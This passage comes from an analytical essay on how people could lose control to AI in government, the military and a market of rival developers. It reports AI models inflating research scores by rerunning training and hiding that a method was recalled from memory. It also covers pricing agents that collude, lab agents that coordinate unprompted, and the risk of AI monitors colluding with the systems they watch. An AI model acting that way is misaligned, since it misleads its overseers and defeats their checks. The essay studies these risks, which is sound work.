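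Errors become still harder to find if the same AI drafts the rules and interprets them. Suppose one copy writes a law that makes a benefit depend on "regular income". Another decides what "regular" means for each claimant, and the minister asks a third whether officials are applying the law as parliament intended. All three could misread the law in the same way, and their reports would not reveal it. Robodebt ended because people outside the department read the law for themselves. That safeguard would be weaker if judges and claimants' lawyers relied on the same model as the department.

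Finally, officials may forget how to do the work themselves. The Emirati training programme teaches staff to use AI agents, but that doesn't necessarily keep them able to assess a tax return without one. The Albanian court said that institutions must be able to suspend an AI system if somebody might have manipulated its data. But a tax office can't suspend its agents for long if none of its staff can audit a company.

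### A model in which skill can only decline

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that this loss of skill would become irreversible. Policy myopia means attending to visible crises while neglecting slower, less visible dangers. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that compete for attention make dramatic events seem more urgent than they are, so governments respond in haste and careful human deliberation starts to look too slow. Governments delegate more decisions to AI and experts in long-term problems leave, until nobody can challenge the AI's recommendations and elections no longer change much.

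The paper turns the last part of this story into an equation. C is the capacity of people in an institution to contest and change the AI's recommendations, and D is the share of decisions that the institution makes without human deliberation. U is 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Each year,

C next year = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

An institution that delegates half of its decisions to AI keeps 48% of its original capacity after 18 years if its staff stay in practice, but only 8% if they don't. Sahoo estimates that without countermeasures, capacity falls past a point of no return after about 18 years. Giving people formal ways to contest decisions delays that point to about 25 years, and protecting the budgets of institutions that work on prevention delays it to about 38.

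The equation assumes much of what the paper sets out to show. It contains two ways to lose capacity and none to gain it, so any institution that keeps delegating a fixed share of its decisions must end up with almost no capacity. In this model, recruitment, training and practice exercises can only slow the decline. Sahoo reports that a complete redesign of government would let capacity recover, but the equation as printed can't produce a recovery.

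Assuming that training restores a tenth of the missing capacity each year is a small change, but it gives a very different result. An institution that delegates half of its decisions and keeps its staff in practice then settles at 71% of its original capacity. Even one that delegates everything and lets its staff go out of practice settles at 37%. The figure of a tenth is invented, but Sahoo's rates are not much better supported, because the paper derives yearly rates for governments from studies of knowledge lost in each round of outsourcing, or of skills lost in a month of relying on AI.

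The point of no return is also an assumption. The paper argues that rebuilding expertise would cost too much once AI did the work better, but it leaves the question of where this threshold lies to further research. A government could decide to pay for expertise that it rarely uses, as many already do for civil defence. Sahoo recommends something similar, with protected budgets and a set of important decisions that people must make themselves, even if this is slower.

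The paper also suggests measuring things such as how often officials challenge AI recommendations and how long policy experts stay in their jobs. The UAE could publish both figures for its cabinet adviser. A fall in challenges would be ambiguous, though, because it could also mean that the advice had improved.

### Would a state still need its citizens?

Citizens might lose control of officials who use AI to run the state, even if the officials kept control of the AI. A state needs people to pay taxes, work as clerks and police officers, and obey most laws without being forced. This gives people influence between elections, and some influence even in states without elections. In March 1920, for example, soldiers seized Berlin and declared a new German government under Wolfgang Kapp. Civil servants refused to carry out its orders, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days.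 AI agents that obeyed whoever controlled the ministries would have kept them running.

Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken this implicit control, as they think oil revenue already does in some states. If AI companies produced most of a country's wealth, its government could pay its police without much tax from citizens, and would have less reason to listen to what citizens want.

The evidence on oil is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Some oil states may have been undemocratic for reasons that predate oil. Botswana is perhaps a more surprising exception than Norway.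 It became independent in 1966, and prospectors found its first big diamond deposit a year later. Diamonds have paid for much of its government ever since, yet in 2024 voters removed the party that had ruled since independence, and it left office peacefully.

A government would also have to get its income from AI by taxing companies, many of them foreign, whereas in most oil-rich autocracies the state owns the oil. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in over four fifths of federal revenue. If wages collapsed, the government would still depend on others for revenue, but it would come to depend on a few AI companies, which might gain the influence that individual taxpayers lost.

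People who stop paying payroll tax can still vote, because the law gives the vote to citizens whether or not they pay tax. A government that wanted to ignore an election would still need officials, judges and police to go along with it. The comparison with oil therefore seems weak as an argument about taxes, at least for established democracies. The argument about labour is stronger, because a fully automated state, unlike an oil state, would not need people to carry out its orders.

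The UAE's programme could show whether agents can do the work of a ministry, but not whether voters would keep control of one. Its citizens don't elect their government, there is no personal income tax, and oil already pays for much of what the state does. Australia's experience with Robodebt gives a better idea of what voters would need. After they changed the government in 2022, the new one set up a royal commission, and senior officials had to explain in public why they had ignored the legal warnings. A commission investigating an agency run by AI might have a complete record of its decisions but no official who could explain them.

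## Could AI systems run armed forces?

In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used AI to find targets, rank them and match them with weapons. Their commanders said people still decided what to strike. In an armed force run by AI, software would make that decision too, or people would have time only to approve its choices. A few weapons already work this way in narrow tasks, and armed forces have stronger reasons than companies to let software decide more.

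### The steps of a strike

A strike involves detecting an object, identifying it, choosing what to attack and with which weapon, approving the attack, and firing. The Pentagon's main software for this work is the Maven Smart System, built by the American data company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, the version used in the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video and intercepted signals, and it shows everything on one map.

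| Step | What the software does | What people do | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Marks possible targets in live video with a yellow box | Correct the marks | AI acts, people can step in |
| Identify | Suggests what the object is | Confirm or reject the label | AI advises |
| Choose | Ranks targets and compares available aircraft and missiles by distance, time and fuel | Select a target and a weapon | AI advises |
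| Approve | Supplies the supporting documents | Decide whether to attack | AI advises |
| Fire | Passes on the order | Give the order in the same program | AI acts after approval |

Maven includes a language model that answers analysts' questions and summarises documents. When the war began, this model was Anthropic's Claude. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the model also ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes.

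A commander who approves every strike still depends on how possible targets were found and identified. If software marks 50 vehicles out of 5,000, the commander chooses among those 50 and may never learn about the rest. Military Times cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, so an analyst who confirmed every label would be wrong about 40% of the time. The system may have improved since those tests.

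Some older weapons have more autonomy than Maven. The Phalanx gun, in service on American warships since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself while the crew watches. Israel's Harpy drone searches an area for enemy radars and dives on any it finds, without human approval. Both weapons have narrow tasks that involve few civilians. For example, hardly anything except a missile flies straight at a warship at that speed. Deciding whether a building is a barracks or a school takes much more knowledge than either task.

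### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of operations in Iran, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that they struck over 13,000 in 38 days, which is about 340 a day.

The time people spent reviewing each target depends on the number of reviewers, which the Pentagon hasn't published. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the best targeting team of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. The table assumes that there were 1,000 targets and that half the staff were on duty at any time, doing nothing but reviewing.

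| Reviewers | Time available | Staff time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 48 hours | 29 minutes |
| 200 | 24 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 2,000 | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| One commander who approves everything and never sleeps | 24 hours | 86 seconds |

If two people had to check each target independently, 20 reviewers would each have seven minutes per target. The real first day was probably less rushed than the top row suggests, because many targets were fixed sites that planners had listed long before. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that military lawyers examine such lists and that reviewers normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* (Zee News) cites people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry into one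 strike, who said that Maven had cut much of the preparation from hours to minutes.

### The school in Minab

That strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Military Times gives a total of at least 168. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. ProPublica reported that President Trump blamed Iran on 7 March, without evidence. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk missile, which Iran doesn't have.

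Accounts of the cause have changed over the year. In March, former officers told Albergotti that people were to blame. Analysts had kept the site on a target list, although satellite images showed new walls and Iranian business listings mentioned the school. In July, three sources told CNN that the targeting software had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that officers ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

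Bloomberg later reported on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Pentagon had cut the teams that protect civilians, and none of their members reviewed the site. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes Palantir's reply that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

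These accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date, but they are hard to reconcile on whether the software gave any warning. It may have warned that a record was old without being able to tell that the building had become a school. All the inside accounts come from people who spoke anonymously, and some of them may have wanted to shift the blame.

AI's role is still unclear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site, whereas Albergotti's sources thought it came from a list planners had compiled over decades. Nobody has shown that an AI system decided on the attack by itself. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public doesn't know how long anyone looked at this target, or whether Claude processed any documents about it.

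More time wouldn't have helped a reviewer who saw only the faulty database, while a program that searched the web might have found the school in seconds. Minab is therefore weak evidence that AI chooses targets worse than people do, and better evidence that people check less when they believe a machine is checking for them. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine old intelligence, and they have already flagged some anomalies.

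### Why war presses harder than markets

A warship under attack may have less than a minute to respond, while a bank with slow loan officers might survive for decades. A missile flying just above the waves comes into a ship's view at roughly 27 kilometres. At 300 metres a second it arrives in 90 seconds, and at 900 metres a second in 30. A crew that needs a minute to decide can't stop the faster missile, so it has to let the ship's gun fire automatically. Faster threat warnings also helped American pilots over Iran. The Washington Institute reports that AI cut the time needed to get a warning to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

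Jamming gives armed forces a reason to use AI that banks don't have. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by radio, and an enemy who blocks the signal makes the drone useless. Suppose a pilot hits 60% of targets while the link works, but jamming cuts it on three flights out of four, so the pilot's overall rate falls to 15%. Software on the drone that hits 40% would then do better overall, although it is less accurate than a pilot with a working link. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Both sides in Ukraine have also steered drones through a thin glass-fibre cable, which nobody can jam and which keeps the pilot in charge, though the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches.

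Armed forces also fear what their opponents might automate. An air force can count an enemy's aircraft, but it can't see whether the aircraft's software waits for human approval, and an update could remove that step overnight. So each side may prepare for an enemy that doesn't wait. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

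Speed clearly helps a ship under attack, but it is doubtful that it helps win a whole war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, says it met its military objectives in under 40 days. Yet by July he had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. If he is right, armed forces may delegate more to AI than would help them win, and they get few chances to find out because major wars are rare.

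### What holds armed forces back

Commanders have their own reasons to keep control. Officers can't plan operations with a weapon if they can't predict what it will do, and armies spend years training soldiers to follow orders exactly. Albergotti found no sign that the American military or Palantir wanted to remove people from strike decisions altogether.

Mistakes can also kill people on an army's own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had very little time to question this.

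Law and allies also restrain armed forces. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and courts can punish a commander but not a program. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime at Minab, though its report isn't binding. Allies can refuse bases or intelligence for attacks they consider unlawful. But these limits didn't stop the Pentagon from cutting its civilian-protection teams before the war. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get AI features that would protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

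### How two automated forces could escalate

Bad advice from AI can bring two countries close to fighting even if people make every decision. In spring 2026 an American analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot wrongly identified it as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, citing CNN, reports that military aircraft were already in the air to support a boarding when the operation was halted. People had hours or days to discover the mistake.

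Automated forces might leave them minutes. Suppose each side's system answers an attack with 1.5 times as much force and takes 30 seconds to do it. After ten minutes and 20 replies, the latest one would be

1.5^20 ≈ 3,300

times as strong as the first shot. A president might have spent those ten minutes being woken and briefed. If each reply had only 0.9 times the force of the attack before it, the exchange would fade to 12% of its original strength in the same time. Speed is therefore dangerous mainly when replies grow.

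Retaliation can escalate even if both sides only mean to match each other's attacks. If each system overestimates the force of an attack by 20%, the 20th reply is 38 times as strong as the first shot. Real forces would run out of weapons, and missiles take time to arrive, so attacks could not keep growing at this rate for long. Cyberattacks and drones at close range come closest to it. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but two enemies have no equivalent body to suspend the fighting. They would have to agree in advance on a pause and trust each other's software to follow it.

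A government might deliberately automate its response to an attack, because a threat is more believable if nobody can call it off. In experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz found that automation may make nuclear threats more credible for this reason. But human doubt has been useful. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported the warning as a false alarm.

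### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test whether language models would escalate conflicts. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident.

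| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Gemini deliberately started an all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because simulated accidents escalated choices that were already extreme to that level. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

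There were only 21 games, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused the change. The games also had winners, and a model may respond differently to a contest than to a request for advice in a real crisis.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger but simpler test. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country in charge and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers.

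These results differ from Payne's partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon at each decision would use one in about 28% of games with 16 decisions, roughly the average length of Payne's games. This is still far below 64%, so having an opponent to beat probably mattered too.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences between the two countries' policies. The test had no human participants for comparison, and its multiple-choice format left out steps such as holding private talks or asking for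 more information.

Comparisons with people have given mixed results. In an earlier wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), six models chose much as people did in the first rounds of four simulated crises, then diverged. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation. Together, the experiments are a good reason to keep such models away from launch decisions, but they provide little evidence of how often a general would follow the models' advice.

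### The rules so far

American policy allows autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on them requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some of these weapons must pass a review by senior officials, but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Two Senate bills meant to protect human judgement and accountability had not passed by late November 2026.

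Governments have made firmer statements about nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will control any decision to use such weapons. The United States and China affirmed this together in November 2024, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*. These commitments would still allow a president to order a nuclear strike because of an AI's false warning.

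Trump and Xi discussed military AI more broadly in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump mentioned "joint guardrails". China's state news agency was vaguer, reporting that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) gives both versions.

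TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, which operations count as major, or how much human involvement is enough. Bessent described the rule as meaning that no major operation should start without a person being involved. The war on Iran would meet that standard because Trump ordered it, and so would a campaign in which a president approves the war and software chooses every target.

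### Who controls a military model?

Even if people stay in charge of military AI, the state and the company that trained it may disagree about who controls it. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and six months later insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to its court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

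Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military must make operational decisions but argues that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, replied that no private company should insert its opinions into the chain of command.

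Courts have split on the designation. A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August, in a case under a different law. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model, so a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law for sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for a company that openly builds in safety limits. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

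The majority was right that training gives a developer unusual power. Unlike a rifle maker, which can't decide after a sale whom soldiers may shoot, a developer can train restrictions into a model that apply every time it is used. The Pentagon has responded by finding more suppliers. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models for its classified networks, and Michael has said that it will never again depend on a single supplier. This weakens any one company's power to refuse. But the Pentagon will still depend on models that private companies trained, and it may find a restriction harder to detect if the developer hasn't announced it.

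## Would many developers keep power divided?

The Pentagon could look for alternatives to Anthropic because other companies also had capable models. If one company controlled every capable AI system, its customers would have to accept its terms, and its government might have to as well. The spread of AI could therefore protect people from domination, even though it makes misuse harder to prevent. How well it protects them depends on whether the developers stay roughly equal, make different mistakes and don't act together.

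### The case for dispersion

When developers compete, their customers can leave, as Hugging Face's staff did when commercial models refused to analyse the July break-in. Competing systems can also check one another. For example, a bank could use one developer's model to look for bad loans among those another developer's model had approved. Mark Zuckerberg gave wide scrutiny as one argument for open models in a 2024 essay, according to Epoch AI.

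The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the opposite of a divided world a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine, and it could leave most everyday decisions to its inhabitants. Its main danger is that nothing outside it could correct it. In a divided world, other states can overtake a badly run state or intervene in it, and its people can emigrate, import better technology or copy a neighbour that is doing well.

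Suppose that each of five equally strong developers has a 10% chance of trying to dominate the world, and that at least three would have to try together to succeed. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least three try is 0.9%, compared with 10% for a lone developer that nobody could stop. However, the chance that at least one tries is 41%. Having more developers therefore reduces the risk of domination but increases the risk from anything that one developer can do alone, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

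### Could one developer pull away?

The five developers might not stay equal, because automated research would favour the one with the most chips. Bostrom expected that an agency with a decisive technological lead could stop others from catching up and so become a singleton.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether AI could do such research alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time to try to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which amounts to no useful improvement, according to the full report of the same title (Owen 2026).

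Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that one would eventually score well by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People would have to check such research carefully, which reduces the benefit of automating it.

The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included descriptions of the human method, but neither model matched its performance. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. The models were evidently limited by their ability to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them.

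Epoch AI tested only one kind of invention, but other studies also found AI weak at original research. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes 936 agents that produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. The studies scored higher than human papers on rigour and clarity, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both results.

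Agents are much better at the smaller tasks that make up research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

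At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. Over a year of 250 working days, that would come to about $600,000, more than the roughly $350,000 a junior researcher there earns. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, while a developer behind it has to pay that price for access or use a weaker model.

Partial automation could therefore widen a lead. By the earlier estimates, compute grows fivefold a year, software improves tenfold, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is 7 months behind. Suppose that automated research doubles the speed of the leader's software progress and that the follower can't copy any of it. The follower would be 9 months behind after one year and 13 after two. Over those two years, the gap in effective compute would grow from tenfold to a thousandfold. In practice followers do copy, so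 these figures are probably too high.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the process by which AI improves AI would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If so, a sudden leap to dominance is unlikely soon. But a developer could still pull ahead through a speed-up that isn't self-sustaining, if its rivals can't afford or imitate it.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

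Even if the developers stay equal, their models may be too alike to check one another. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces this concern to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring system can look best to each organisation but leave society worse off, because the organisations all make the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of errors that language models share, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

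Newer models fit this pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide as much information about the average error as this number of independent models:

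n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table compares the correlation of 0.56 with 0.2, a typical value for human forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, and finds a correlation of 0.77 for three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions.

| Number of judges | Worth if errors correlate at 0.2 | Worth if errors correlate at 0.56 |
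|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.8 |

At a correlation of 0.56, adding developers helps little, because any number of them would be worth less than two independent ones. The formula doesn't predict how often a majority vote would be right, but a vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

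*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that some of the agreement found by such measurements may only mean that certain questions are hard for every model. When Hossain and colleagues controlled for difficulty, measured by how often weaker models failed, the correlation among leading models hardly changed. But models don't always fail together. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90.

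The spread of AI could ease or worsen this problem. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models were equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8. However, the small models were much less accurate, and the mixed group's majority vote was slightly worse than a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok. Followers that train on a leader's answers may also copy its mistakes, in which case distillation would add developers without adding as many independent opinions.

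Shared errors can give separate companies a kind of joint power that none of them intended. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If the firms had chosen independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for any of the jobs, but a suitable applicant whom every model underrates is in much the same position as if one employer controlled all the jobs.

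In a related simulation, however, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Shared errors are most dangerous where one system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. As Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out, a failure that all the systems share looks like confirmation to the person supervising them.

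### Could AI systems act together against people?

AI systems that belong to different owners will also deal with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes three ways this can go wrong. Miscoordination means systems with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Conflict means systems with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for all of them. Collusion means systems cooperate when people want them to compete.

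Its driving experiment shows how easily models can fail to coordinate, even when they share a goal. The researchers trained one model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to do so by moving left, as in India. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while untrained models failed in 2 of 40. Differences between models may therefore make them worse at working together, even though they make them better at catching each other's mistakes. Communication would solve many such problems, though not always in a split-second emergency.

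Making every system obey its owner would not prevent conflict, since owners may want incompatible things. It also would not prevent collusion that benefits them. Calvano and colleagues (2020) let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market, without instructing them to cooperate or letting them communicate. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and to punish a rival's price cut with cuts of their own before gradually raising prices again. German petrol stations that adopted pricing software may have benefited in a similar way, at their customers' expense.

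Collusion by AI systems against their owners would be more serious, because it could defeat the plan of using one developer's AI to watch another's. It would require systems with goals their owners don't share, and some way for those systems to recognise and trust one another. Similar models might collude more easily, since *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that systems built from the same base model may be better at predicting one another's behaviour.

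Gradient Institute also reports that in 2026 agents inside leading AI laboratories, each meant to work alone, found one another and began to cooperate without explicit instructions. This is evidence that agents can coordinate without anyone planning it, but not that rival companies' systems would join forces against their owners. That danger remains much more speculative than shared errors or price-fixing.

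### What a divided world can't easily repair

Many rivals may also fail to agree on rules that would protect people. Bostrom saw the ability to solve such problems as the main advantage of a good singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. It could stop arms races, prevent one group from using a technological advantage to seize most resources, and block forms of competition that lead to terrible outcomes. Independent powers may be unable to do these things even if they all want to.

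Such agreements sometimes work. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, nearly every country agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It helped that few companies made those chemicals, substitutes were becoming available, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Limits on delegating to AI would be harder to agree on, because a bank can secretly change its software and may gain a lot by doing so.

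| What goes wrong | In a singleton | Among many rivals |
|---|---|---|
| An owner or ruler abuses its power | Nobody outside can intervene, and people have nowhere to go | Rivals can overtake it, intervene or take in its people |
| Every AI system has the same fault | One order can correct it everywhere, if the singleton notices and wants to | Each owner has to correct it separately, and some may refuse |
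| An arms race begins | The singleton can stop it | Each side may continue because the others do |
| AI replaces people in most decisions | The singleton can reverse this, but nobody can force it to | A country can go back, but may fall behind those that don't |

In a world where power is divided, people can correct failures most easily when only some countries fail. They can emigrate from a badly governed country to a better one, and reformers can point to a successful neighbour. Neither is possible if competition has pushed every country to hand the same decisions to AI. Competition also rewards strength, whether or not that strength serves people. If keeping people in charge weakened a country's economy or army, other countries could overtake it.

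A singleton wouldn't necessarily be safer than a world of many powers. Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, and that it might last forever if it could detect and suppress every challenge. A world of many powers could try several ways of governing AI and keep those that work, so its mistakes would be less likely to be permanent.

Having many developers makes rule by a single owner less likely, at least while none of them can automate its research well enough to leave the others behind. But it doesn't determine how much each owner delegates to AI. If 20 rival banks all let AI approve their loans, the loan officers don't control lending, even though no single owner does.

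## What control would people lose if AI systems obeyed their owners?

What control people would lose if AI did what its owners wanted depends on which people and what kind of control we mean. For example, loan officers would lose control of lending even if every bank's AI were intent-aligned, but a bank's board could still give the AI new instructions.

How much control people would lose also depends on how much they have now, which is far from complete. David Manheim made this point in a comment on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), a draft about how people could permanently lose influence even if developers knew how to build AI that never resists being switched off. He noted that even in a democracy, a majority that wants a company to turn off a particular data centre can't be sure of getting its way.

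### Five kinds of control over a tax office

People can control an institution by setting its goals, understanding its decisions, vetoing them, withholding the cooperation it needs, or taking the work back. Suppose a national tax office hands its work to obedient AI agents, which read tax returns, decide what each taxpayer owes and collect it from bank accounts.

| Kind of control | In an ordinary tax office | After agents take over the work |
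|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Parliament sets the tax rates, and a minister decides which kinds of evasion to pursue | Both still give the orders |
| Understanding | An examiner can explain why a bakery owes $4,000 | The agents can explain it, but few people could check the explanation |
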